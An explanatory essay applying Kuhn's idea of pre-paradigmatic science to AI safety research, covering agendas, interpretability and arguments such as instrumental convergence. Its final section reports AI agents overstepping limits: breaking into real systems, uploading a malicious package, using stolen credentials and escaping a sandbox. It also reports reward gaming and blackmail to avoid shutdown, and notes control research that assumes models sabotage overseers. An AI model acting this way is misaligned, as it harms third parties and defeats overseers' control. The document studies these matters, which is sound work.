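# Pre-paradigmatic research in AI safety and how to judge foundational work on unknown unknowns

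## What Kuhn meant by a field without a paradigm

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems already in use, but part of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers who work on that part do not agree on basic concepts, methods, or even what would count as a result. They often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", a word that comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who turned to the history and then the philosophy of science. In using it, they are claiming that sciences begin without a paradigm and that theirs does not have one yet.

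In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a science develops in stages. At first, rival schools start from different foundations. Then one school produces an achievement so striking that most of the next generation adopts it. The field now has a paradigm, a set of shared concepts, methods and model solutions that determines which problems its members work on and what counts as solving them. A long period of "normal science" follows, in which researchers solve puzzles inside the paradigm without questioning it. If enough troublesome puzzles remain unsolved, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, and a new one may replace it in a scientific revolution. The book is famous for its account of these revolutions, but the label "pre-paradigmatic" that AI safety researchers use comes from a short early chapter on the stage before the first paradigm, which Kuhn thought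 a field leaves for good.

### Rival schools

Kuhn's first example is the study of light. Before Newton, one group held that light consisted of particles streaming from bodies. Another explained it as a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and still another as an interaction between the medium and something the eye sent out. Each school emphasised the observations its own theory explained best, and either adjusted the theory to cover the rest or left them for later. Observation could hardly settle the dispute, because the schools did not agree on which observations a theory had to explain.

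A writer in a field without a paradigm could take no shared beliefs for granted, so each one "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations", as Kuhn put it. He wrote books that anyone curious about the subject could read, whereas later scientists wrote short papers for colleagues. In those books he argued with other schools as much as he described nature.

Fact-gathering also suffers without a paradigm, because every fact looks about as relevant as every other and people collect whatever is easiest to find. The natural histories of heat that Francis Bacon and his followers compiled in the seventeenth century listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which was far too complex for any theory of the time. Such compilers could also leave out important facts. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff bounces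 off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it. Electrical repulsion caused the bounce, but it looked mechanical to the writers, so they left it out.

Kuhn wrote that the members of the early schools were scientists, and that Newton drew on concepts and techniques they had worked out. He still called what they produced together "something less than science", though he did not mean this as contempt.

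### Electricity before and after Franklin

Kuhn's most detailed example of a field without a paradigm is electricity. He wrote that in the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of its nature as important experimenters, although most of these experimenters read one another's work.

One group of electricians took attraction, and the production of charge by rubbing, as the basic facts. They explained repulsion away as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off serious study of conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered, for as long as they could. A second group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, but they too could explain only the simplest conduction effects. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but they had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. All three groups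 had real theories supported by experiments, but each theory had trouble with effects that another explained well.

The fluid theorists found the way out of this pre-paradigm state because of their bias. They thought electricity was a fluid, so several of them tried to bottle it. In the 1740s, at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge and releases it in a single shock. Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring nature at random would have discovered it.

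Benjamin Franklin worked on the Leyden jar almost from the start of his electrical research. He held that charging a jar adds no fluid to it overall, because the inside gains what the outside loses, and the glass stops the fluid from flowing back until a conductor joins the two sides. Kuhn judged this explanation the most effective argument for Franklin's theory as a whole. With the theory, Franklin and his immediate successors could account about equally well for nearly all the effects that had divided the schools. Electricians adopted it despite a known gap. It never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, since for Franklin a negative charge was only a shortage of fluid.

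Afterwards, people stopped going back to first principles in every book and built specialised instruments for a narrower range of questions. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb's law of electrical force came from this kind of work. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and had found no simple regularity. Coulomb designed his apparatus to measure the force between point charges because he already accepted that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

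Electricians still disagreed for years over Robert Symmer's 1759 proposal that there were two electrical fluids rather than one. But they soon concluded that no experiment could settle the question, and both camps kept using what Franklin's theory had given them. Those who rejected the theory altogether fared worse. Franklin reported that Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

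### Two senses of "paradigm"

Readers complained, with reason, that Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for too many things. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two uses. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn reduced these to two. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything that the members of a scientific community share, including laws, beliefs about what the world is made of, values (such as a preference for quantitative predictions) and standard examples. He suggested calling this a "disciplinary matrix". In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a concrete solved problem that a field treats as a model for later work. He called this an "exemplar".

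Kuhn thought exemplars were the deeper idea, and he illustrated them with the way students learn physics. Every physics student learns Newton's second law, $f = ma$, but knowing the formula is not enough to solve problems, because it takes a different form in each one. For a falling body it becomes $mg = m\,d^2s/dt^2$, and for a simple pendulum $mg\sin\theta = -ml\,d^2\theta/dt^2$. Students regularly report that they understood a chapter perfectly and then could not do the exercises at the end. By doing the exercises, they learn to see a new situation as like one they have already solved.

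Researchers learn in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see a pendulum as the same kind of case. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid swinging body as a collection of Galileo's idealised pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water flows from an opening by finding a way to treat the flow like Huygens's pendulum. A newcomer would have learned almost nothing from the general law behind all three solutions, that "actual descent equals potential ascent".

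According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and it sets the standard by which researchers judge a proposed solution. Researchers in a field without a shared exemplar can still produce clever work, but they have no agreed example to compare it with, which makes it harder to judge whether a piece of theory is any good.

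In the postscript, Kuhn also withdrew the idea of a field with no paradigm at all, writing that each of the early schools has its own. A mature field has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. "Pre-paradigmatic" is therefore best read as meaning that a field has no *shared* paradigm, though its members may be working within several.

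### What a first paradigm has to do

For Kuhn, a first paradigm only has to do better than its rivals on a few problems that practitioners already see as acute. It need not solve any of them completely, and it never explains all the facts. At the start it is "largely a promise of success", and normal science is the work of fulfilling that promise.

But one part of this condition is hard to meet, because the schools must already agree that certain problems are acute. Otherwise, a school that does better on those problems will persuade nobody outside it. In electricity, the Leyden jar seems to have supplied such a problem, since anyone who touched it could feel that there was something to explain.

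Kuhn came back to the subject in a reply to his critics, which the philosophers Lakatos and Musgrave published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). There he used the name "proto-sciences" for fields that generate testable conclusions but develop as philosophy and the arts do, through constant criticism and fresh starts. Chemistry before the mid-eighteenth century was one, and so were many of the social sciences of his own day. Such a field matures, he wrote, when it acquires a theory that meets four conditions:

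- The field makes concrete predictions about some range of natural phenomena.
- For some interesting class of those phenomena, the predictions succeed consistently.
- The predictive techniques rest on a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them.
- Improving them is hard, at times hard enough to need the very best people.

Ptolemy's astronomy met the test of consistency, since it always predicted the positions of the planets within known limits of error. Astrology failed it because, with a couple of exceptions such as the tides, astrologers could not say in advance which of their predictions would come true.

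These conditions describe a mature field, but in the same reply Kuhn denied that any method could turn a proto-science into a science. Some social scientists hoped to raise their field's standing by first legislating agreement on fundamentals and then solving puzzles. Kuhn thought they had badly misread him. He held that until a guiding theory emerges, the best available strategy is to keep criticising and proposing alternatives, as his opponent Karl Popper recommended for all of science.

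### Doubts about the model

It is controversial whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever happened, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009). Stephen Toulmin argued that deep revisions are more common and less dramatic than Kuhn supposed, and are part of ordinary science. The encyclopedia's entry on Kuhn notes that the discovery of DNA's structure transformed biology without a preceding crisis of the kind he described.

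A more awkward doubt is that Kuhn chose the historical cases he used as evidence. In *The Ambiguous Legacy of Kuhn's Structure for Normative Philosophy of Science*, Tsou applies to him a dilemma that the philosopher Joseph Pitt posed in 2001. If an author picks cases because they support his thesis, he may have distorted the history to fit. If he picks them at random, nobody knows how many would be enough. Tsou thinks both problems apply to Kuhn. Kuhn supports his theory of revolutions mainly with three episodes, the Copernican, the chemical and the Einsteinian, and he plays down the continuity between Newton and Einstein, even though special relativity yields Newton's laws as a limiting case. A sample that included the shift from behaviourist to cognitive psychology might have made scientific change look much more gradual. Tsou does not conclude that case studies are worthless, only that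 Pitt's dilemma shows where to question them.

Moti Mizrahi, a harsher critic, calls Kuhn "patient zero" for "anecdotiasis", the habit of backing general claims about science with cherry-picked stories, as Bryant (2018) reports in *Each Kuhn Mutually Incommensurable*. Kindi replies in *The Kuhnian Strawman* that Kuhn never meant to infer his model from history, and built it as a philosophical model to challenge an idealised image of science. Mizrahi points out that the model then needs some support other than the historical cases, and it is hard to see what that could be.

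Mizrahi, in *Kuhnian History of Science and the "Great Man" of Science Model*, also went through the index of Kuhn's book and found that 31 famous men account for 49% of the page references, compared with 22% for Kuhn's own theoretical terms. An index is a crude measure, but the complaint is relevant to the Franklin case, where the work of many people goes under one name, a practice Kuhn himself called an "unfortunate simplification".

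Most of these objections are about revolutions. The evidence about the stage before a first paradigm is even thinner. Kuhn discusses optics and electricity but gives only a few words each to the other fields he lists (heat before Joseph Black, historical geology before James Hutton). All of these fields eventually acquired a paradigm, so they don't show how often fields with competing schools do so, or how long such a field can go without agreement before outsiders should doubt it. Kuhn left open which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm. He also set medicine, technology and law apart when he described the outward signs of a first paradigm, such as specialist journals and societies, because those fields exist mainly to meet an outside social need.

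New disciplines still adopted the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a field with competing schools and no settled theory could cite Kuhn's early stage to present itself as a science in its infancy, which helps with prestige and funding. Kuhn gave such fields little encouragement. People disagree about whether AI safety has a better claim to the label.

### The terms from AI safety

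*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems on data and feedback instead of programming their goals line by line, and a system can learn to behave well in training without its developers knowing what it will do in situations that training didn't cover.

*Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet. Researchers single it out because people might be unable to check its work or undo its mistakes.

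A *research agenda* is a stated set of questions with an argument that answering them would reduce a risk. When the risk comes from a future system, researchers have to rely heavily on the argument because nobody can test the answers on that system yet.

*Foundational work* is research on basic concepts and theory, meant to help with many later problems rather than to fix one. Asking what it means for a system to have a goal is foundational work, while trying to stop a particular chatbot from giving dangerous advice is not.

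*Unknown unknowns* are ways a system could fail that nobody has yet thought of. Engineers can only test for failures they can describe, so they can't write tests for these. Some researchers look to basic theory for protection against such failures.

Much of this theory began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. He first meant to build advanced AI, but came to think that making it safe was the harder problem, and the institute shifted its work to safety. Its researchers developed *agent foundations*, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.

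## Does the description fit AI safety?

AI safety researchers use "pre-paradigmatic" loosely. A member of the team that runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion takes place, once complained that most people who use the word don't seem to have read Kuhn, though this was an impression and not based on a survey. Some researchers mean that nobody understands the basic concepts, others that the field has no common methods, and others that researchers can make little use of one another's results. Each of these is true of some parts of AI safety and false of others.

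### Confusion about the basic concepts

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies agency (what it is for a system to pursue goals), makes the boldest claim. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he wrote that researchers lack even "the right frames for thinking about the problems", and that finding them is a central part of the job. He quoted Kuhn on optics before Newton and drew practical advice from the passage. Newcomers should expect to spend a lot of effort explaining why they chose their problems and tools, because their readers share neither. (Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks they should aim for results that rivals find impressive instead.)

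In *The Plan*, Wentworth explained what he meant by confusion. Researchers can always choose a measurable proxy for the property they care about and get better at it. But he doesn't expect progress on today's proxies to lead to aligned advanced AI, just as extending the range of gliders wouldn't get anyone to the moon. He still sees a role for engineering, because people often learn what they have misunderstood by trying to build something and failing.

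According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but alignment hasn't improved enough to match the higher stakes. Wentworth could accept this and reply that the measures are proxies. He could discount any measured progress in the same way, which makes his view hard to test.

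Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, gives a milder version. Its *Pre-paradigmatic* uses the word to mean that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, and the group describes much of its own work as looking for definitions. Researchers do agree on a cluster of problems, and a first paradigm needs that kind of agreement to win over rival schools.

Some alignment researchers reject the label "pre-paradigmatic". One, who is not part of effective altruism (a movement whose donors fund much of this work), reported seeing the term almost only on forums and in courses connected with that movement. Posts that adopted a paradigm and designed a safety mechanism within it attracted little attention there. The same researcher warned that funders who want to support pre-paradigmatic work give people a reason never to leave that stage.

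### Shimi's case against a single paradigm

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, agrees that alignment has no paradigm but doesn't think it should look for just one. He compares alignment with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to compute. A trained reader can tell where a new complexity theory paper fits without knowing who wrote it, because it proves one of a few familiar kinds of result. With a new alignment post, the reader usually has to know the author and their school of thought.

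Shimi attributes the difference to the fact that Kuhn's examples are sciences that study a phenomenon, such as electricity, whereas alignment is the search for a solution to a problem. Shimi states the problem as "Make AIs well-behaved" and points out that both "AIs" and "well-behaved" still need definitions.

He sees two ways to fit this into one paradigm and dislikes both. Researchers could try to explain some fundamental idea, such as agency, hoping that this would make a solution obvious. Historically, that has taken decades at best, and advanced AI may arrive sooner. Or they could settle the two definitions now and all work on the resulting problem, but it might be the wrong one. For example, "inner alignment" is the question of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its training was meant to give it. This question only makes sense if "AIs" means systems that learn through training,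 so nobody would have asked it if the field had adopted an early definition that covered only hand-written programs.

Shimi would rather have several paradigms side by side, with every project stating what it assumes about the two terms. Some readers replied that such a framework is itself a step towards a paradigm, and he largely agreed. Others doubted that anyone was demanding a single paradigm, and he answered that he had heard the demand mostly in private conversations.

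These replies don't refute his point about what kind of field alignment is. Kuhn set medicine apart from sciences like optics, and if alignment is more like medicine, it can mature without ever having a single paradigm.

### Interpretability has methods but disputes its goals

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the inside of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its answers. People often call their field pre-paradigmatic too. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argued that it never was, because it took over a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of the mind through networks of simple units. Interpretability researchers find out what an artificial neuron does by looking for the inputs that activate it most, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with animals' brain cells in 1959. They also switch off parts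 of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do by cooling brain tissue. The field also took its idea of a good result from neuroscience, where researchers had reported a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston. Interpretability researchers later reported one that responds to Donald Trump.

Sharkey divides the history into two waves. From about 2012 to 2021, showing that a network contained structure people could understand was enough to count as a contribution. But many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Researchers then turned to sparse dictionary learning, which breaks a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

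By 2025 this second wave had also run into problems. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a "feature", and larger dictionaries kept splitting features into smaller ones. Sharkey calls this a crisis in Kuhn's sense, which a field can only have if it already has a paradigm.

He also admits that the answer depends on the parent field. Interpretability could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. Adam Shai, replying to Sharkey, guessed that people who use the label mean that the field has no *good* paradigm. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* supports that reading with a thought experiment about microprocessors, which engineers understand completely. Switching off parts of a chip one by one would not reveal how it works, so researchers may learn little about a neural network from the same technique.

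Researchers also disagree about what interpretability methods are for. Some want to measure progress by results on practical safety tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against this, warning that methods that do well on such tasks could crowd out those that produce understanding. A shared paradigm would have settled this disagreement, so in this respect interpretability is still pre-paradigmatic.

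### Whether researchers "stack"

In a field with a paradigm, extra researchers can usually speed things up. Nate Soares of MIRI says researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time, and he saw nothing like this among the people who lead research agendas in alignment. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who is best known for proposals on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, gain nothing from each other's programmes, and that adding Wentworth speeds up neither. Soares didn't think anyone was at fault, because there are very many possible approaches and each newcomer with a strong intuition tends to set off in a new direction.

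How much this matters depends on how long each direction takes. Soares offered a toy model in which every approach would succeed after exactly 30 years, so pursuing ten approaches would bring a solution no sooner than pursuing one. A reply pointed out that this result depends heavily on the time being exactly 30 years. If the time to success instead follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years, the expected wait for the first success among $n$ independent approaches is $30/n$ years, or three years for ten approaches.

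But an exponential distribution also allows success in the first week, which is implausible for a deep theoretical problem. If each approach needs at least 20 years, plus a random further time averaging 10 years, the expected time until the first of ten parallel approaches succeeds is $20 + 10/10 = 21$ years. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the work has to happen in sequence, which nobody has measured. Both models also assume that every approach eventually works. If most fail, as another reply suggested, spreading out at least makes it more likely that someone is pursuing one that works.

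Other replies disputed the observation itself. Several groups work on interpretability and on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they can't check directly), and both areas have grown. Work on sparse dictionaries is a good example of researchers building on one another. The method had a fault called shrinkage, and within a year several teams had proposed remedies, which looks a lot like Kuhn's normal science. A less charitable reply was that a researcher who has failed for years to interest others in a direction may have chosen a bad one. Others blamed incentives, since journals require authors to build on earlier work, while forums reward a neat reinvention.

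Soares was mainly describing theorists, and one of them, Abram Demski, has given a similar but more hopeful account. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* quotes Demski, who works on agent foundations, on a decade in which research partners slowly drifted apart. Then his conversations with colleagues changed, and it seemed to him that their separate explorations had led them to "a shared space".

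### About seventy agendas

The same review is the most detailed recent count of what the field is working on. It covers the year to November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas, up from about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers say they also searched more thoroughly, and they estimate that the field itself is growing by around 20% a year.

The count is rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the organisations they covered, found that three titles listed under its name did not exist, though the links led to real work. The compilers also say they mostly capture work that someone could already write a paper about, so they have probably missed some of the early theoretical work that "pre-paradigmatic" describes best.

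Arb Research counts work as an agenda if it shares methods, aims or just a circle of people, so its seventy agendas are not seventy schools in Kuhn's sense. They range from Anthropic's research on circuits (the mechanisms inside a network), which is a tightly organised programme, to "iterative alignment" (adjusting models according to what they produce), which has no leader and occupies an estimated 500 or more full-time staff across the industry.

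The agendas differ more deeply in their assumptions about how hard alignment is. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and models don't easily become deceptive. In the worst case, models seek power and deceive people without having practised it. Researchers working on "control" assume the worst case and study how to get useful work out of a model that is trying to sabotage its overseers. Someone who expects the optimistic case may accept the results of every control experiment and still see little use in the work.

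Agendas overlap more in the problems they address. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* website matches them to 13 core problems from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad:

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
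| A system has reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
| A plan that prevents catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

These are the compilers' guesses about what each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They describe the list as one view of the field, but the top three rows support Dovetail's claim that researchers share problems even where they share little else.

### What belongs to AI safety at all

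Any such count depends on how the field is defined. Arb Research left out misuse, policy and AI rights. *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* uses a much narrower definition, covering only work that directly tries to align superintelligence, and concedes that the exact boundary is debatable.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a much wider boundary. Under their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often talk and act as if they held another. Researchers tend to describe the field as concerned with catastrophic risks from future systems, and increasingly treat it as a branch of safety engineering. This leaves work on bias, privacy and misinformation at the margins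 of the field or outside it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe how people use the term "AI safety" and ask which concept of it would be best to have. They argue that the wide one lets people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. They point out that a field's boundaries influence who works with whom, who sets research standards and whom governments consult as experts.

There is evidence that the boundary separates people in practice. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. But 51% of researchers with at least two papers had a record that mixed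 safety and ethics terms, so the fields may be less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests. The study also didn't cover preprints or forums such as LessWrong, where Wentworth publishes most of his work.

Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two complaints. Critics of safety research say it draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Critics of ethics research say calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on. A single paradigm covering both camps looks unlikely. Under the wide definition, the field doesn't need one, because its members share an aim rather than a theory.

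### Where the label fits in 2026

| Part of the field | Shared problems | Shared methods | Agreement on what counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Largely | No | No |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Largely | Yes, many from neuroscience | Disputed |
| Training and testing current models | Yes | Yes | For current models, partly; for superintelligence, no |
| AI safety as a whole | Disputed | No | No |

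"Pre-paradigmatic" suits agent foundations in nearly every sense. Interpretability looks more like a field with a paradigm that many of its members find unsatisfactory.

Work on current models is the hardest case, because agreement about it can be shallow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) groups priorities under risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control. It divides development into specifying, building and verifying a system. Almost any engineering project has these stages, so researchers could accept them all and still disagree about whether today's methods will work on a superintelligence.

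*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports a "lack of stable scientific consensus", but attributes this to the pace of technological change rather than confusion about concepts. If that is right, researchers in this part of the field already have methods they can share, but the systems change before they can agree on the results.

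## How researchers study systems that do not yet exist

Engineers usually trust a test because they test the same kind of thing people will later use, under similar conditions, and because they can fix what breaks and test again. Researchers who worry about superintelligence can test only today's models, which may differ from later ones in the ways that would make the later ones dangerous. Adam Shimi, who argued against a single paradigm for alignment, has compared the task to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. A doctor could study related diseases and reason about what the new one might do, but couldn't run a drug trial.

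### Six assumptions behind ordinary testing

Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing, and gives reasons to think all six may fail in alignment. Most of the reasons concern "strong optimisation", his term for a very great ability to figure things out and change the world.

A bridge engineer designs for the heaviest load the bridge will plausibly face. Nobody knows a comparable bound on what an AI system could do, apart from the laws of physics. Human ability doesn't seem to be one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that in Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Shimi says that assuming a bound only because it makes a proof possible is "not an argument, just a wish". He thinks researchers must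 either solve the problem without a bound, find a bound that holds, or enforce one.

Researchers also can't study a superintelligence directly, the way they can measure a fluid in a tank. Geologists and archaeologists can't observe past events either, but they can examine the traces those events left.

Apollo engineers reached the Moon by testing parts until they broke, fixing them and testing again. Researchers may not be able to repeat tests of a superintelligence safely, because if it escaped human control, there might be no second attempt.

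A physicist can predict how a gas in a box will behave by averaging over the states its molecules could be in. Shimi calls the general assumption behind this method "relaxed ergodicity", which amounts to expecting the future to resemble the present. Strong optimisation undermines this assumption because an optimiser seeks out states that would almost never arise by chance, and an average gives those states almost no weight.

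Scientists also isolate what they study, which can mean leaving out something important. A cipher can be secure in theory but leak its key through the power consumption of the chip that runs it, because the cryptographers left power out of their model. Similarly, a capable AI system might exploit whatever its designers left out of their model.

Finally, researchers assume that a system will react predictably when they intervene, which can be wrong. A cancer drug that blocks one signalling pathway may lead the tumour to adapt and use another, and training that punishes visible misbehaviour might teach a model to hide it. Shimi was least sure how to describe this assumption. A reader, Robert Kirk, pointed out that he had conflated the unpredictability of complex systems with the tendency of a strong optimiser to find any route left open. People may be able to predict the outcome a strong optimiser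 will reach, but not the route it will take.

These failures make one another worse. If researchers can't bound what a system can do, they can't tell how bad a failed first attempt would be, so they can't safely rely on trial and error. That means they can't just wait until the system exists and study it directly. And if a system can act through channels nobody modelled, or get around an intervention, there are more ways for the future to differ from the present.

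Shimi grants that other fields break some of these assumptions, and asks colleagues to debate his doubts rather than accept them. But all six doubts depend on strong optimisation, so they are not independent reasons for worry. If advanced AI turns out to act more like a capable employee than a relentless optimiser, most of them become much weaker.

### Three arguments borrowed from computer science

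In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker doubts that anyone can align a technology by theorising about it before it exists. He notes that people on LessWrong identified the basic problems in the 2000s but pictured AI as a discrete block of code and did not anticipate machine learning. This is a good reason to distrust theories that depend on how an AI system is built. But theoretical computer scientists often prove things about every possible program or input, and Shimi has compared three well-known alignment arguments to their methods.

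**Arguments about most goals.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence* holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. Alex Turner and colleagues made this precise for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They considered every version of a goal produced by swapping its rewards between states. In environments with certain symmetries, most of these versions favour such intermediate aims.

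Suppose an agent in a toy model can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among $n$ others, and its goal ranks all $n+1$ outcomes without ties. Shutdown is the best choice only if its outcome ranks first, which happens in $1/(n+1)$ of the possible rankings. With nine other outcomes, 90% of goals favour staying on. Researchers extend this to real systems by arguing that developers can't specify a goal exactly, so they will probably get one of the many that favour staying on.

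Shimi compares this with *smoothed analysis*. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints, is fast in practice but takes exponentially long on some inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the discrepancy by adding a little random noise to each input and finding the worst average running time:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_g\,[\,T(x+\sigma g)\,]$$

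Here $T$ is the running time, $x$ the input, $g$ the noise and $\sigma$ its size. The result is small because slow inputs are so isolated that a slight change makes them fast. Goals that don't favour staying on would be similarly isolated, except that developers are trying to find them.

The argument is weakest where it moves from counting possible goals to predicting which ones training will produce. Swapping rewards between states is not a small change, and training doesn't produce goals that way. A count gives a probability only if training is about equally likely to produce each possible goal, and neither Bostrom nor Turner claims that it is. Alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso objects that although most mathematically possible agents might well fake good behaviour, developers don't draw their models from that set.

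Researchers can show that a problem has no solution by showing that an easier one has none. This works when any solution to the harder problem would also give a solution to the easier one. Shimi uses this reasoning to defend *Goodhart's law*, which says that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for when someone optimises it hard. For example, someone who only puts on running shoes to go running could measure their exercise by counting shoe changes, but if they tried to maximise the count, they would spend the day changing shoes. One objection is that the law assumes a fixed true objective, while people's values change. Shimi replies that a fixed target should be easier to hit than a moving one, so if proxies fail for the fixed target, they will also fail for the moving one.

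This works for a method that has to cope with anything a target might do, including staying still. It doesn't show that the way human values actually change makes them a harder target. People often come to like what they have, for instance, which would make the target easier to hit. The inference also applies only to failure, since a method that succeeds on the easier problem may still fail on the harder one.

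**Results that rule out a class of arguments.** P is the class of problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly (in polynomial time), and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. Whether the two are the same was still unknown in June 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). But complexity theorists have proved that three families of techniques can't settle the question on their own, so anyone with a new proof can first check whether it relies only on those techniques.

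Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, has a similar use. A system can understand what people want without caring about it, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. This answers an argument newcomers often make, that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise what its developers meant and act accordingly. The thesis has exceptions, since some goals require a minimum of competence, but they don't support the newcomers' argument.

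The thesis is not a theorem, unlike the barriers in complexity theory. It also doesn't count against any argument that adds another premise. Garriga-Alonso's optimism, for example, depends on what models learn about good and bad from human text.

Some barriers in AI safety have been proved. Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* includes an informal version of a theorem by Ida Mattsson, Vincent Conitzer and others. According to the theorem, no assistant can help well-meaning people as much as possible, avoid helping ill-meaning people just as much, and also give advice that doesn't depend on who is asking. For example, someone who wants to upset a coworker and someone who fears that a coworker will upset them need much the same list of tactics. The theorem applies to assistants nobody has built yet, but the informal version doesn't quantify the trade-off.

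### What the agents of 2026 changed

None of these arguments predicts what a particular system will do. Researchers can learn more about that from real agents, which by 2026 could work alone for more than a day.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated four incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was instructed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

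Isolation failed here because of human error. A case at OpenAI is closer to what Shimi had in mind. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software vulnerability.

Past behaviour was also a poor guide. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, because nobody had tested the models on an exercise with no legitimate solution and mixed signs of being real. Anthropic then built such a test. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it's hard to know what they would do in a real one.

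Direct access has improved the most, but researchers can have full access to what an agent did and still not know why. Anthropic's researchers could restart an incident from a chosen point and change the evidence in front of the model, which no archaeologist can do. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's first report took this as evidence of what it believed. But when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

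Developers can also redo much of their work. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. This is much like the Apollo approach, and it works as long as people notice each failure and can recover from it.

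Interventions have had mixed results. A reward meant to make Mythos Preview more honest led it to add too many disclaimers. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that some fairly simple additions to training reduced "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, to almost zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

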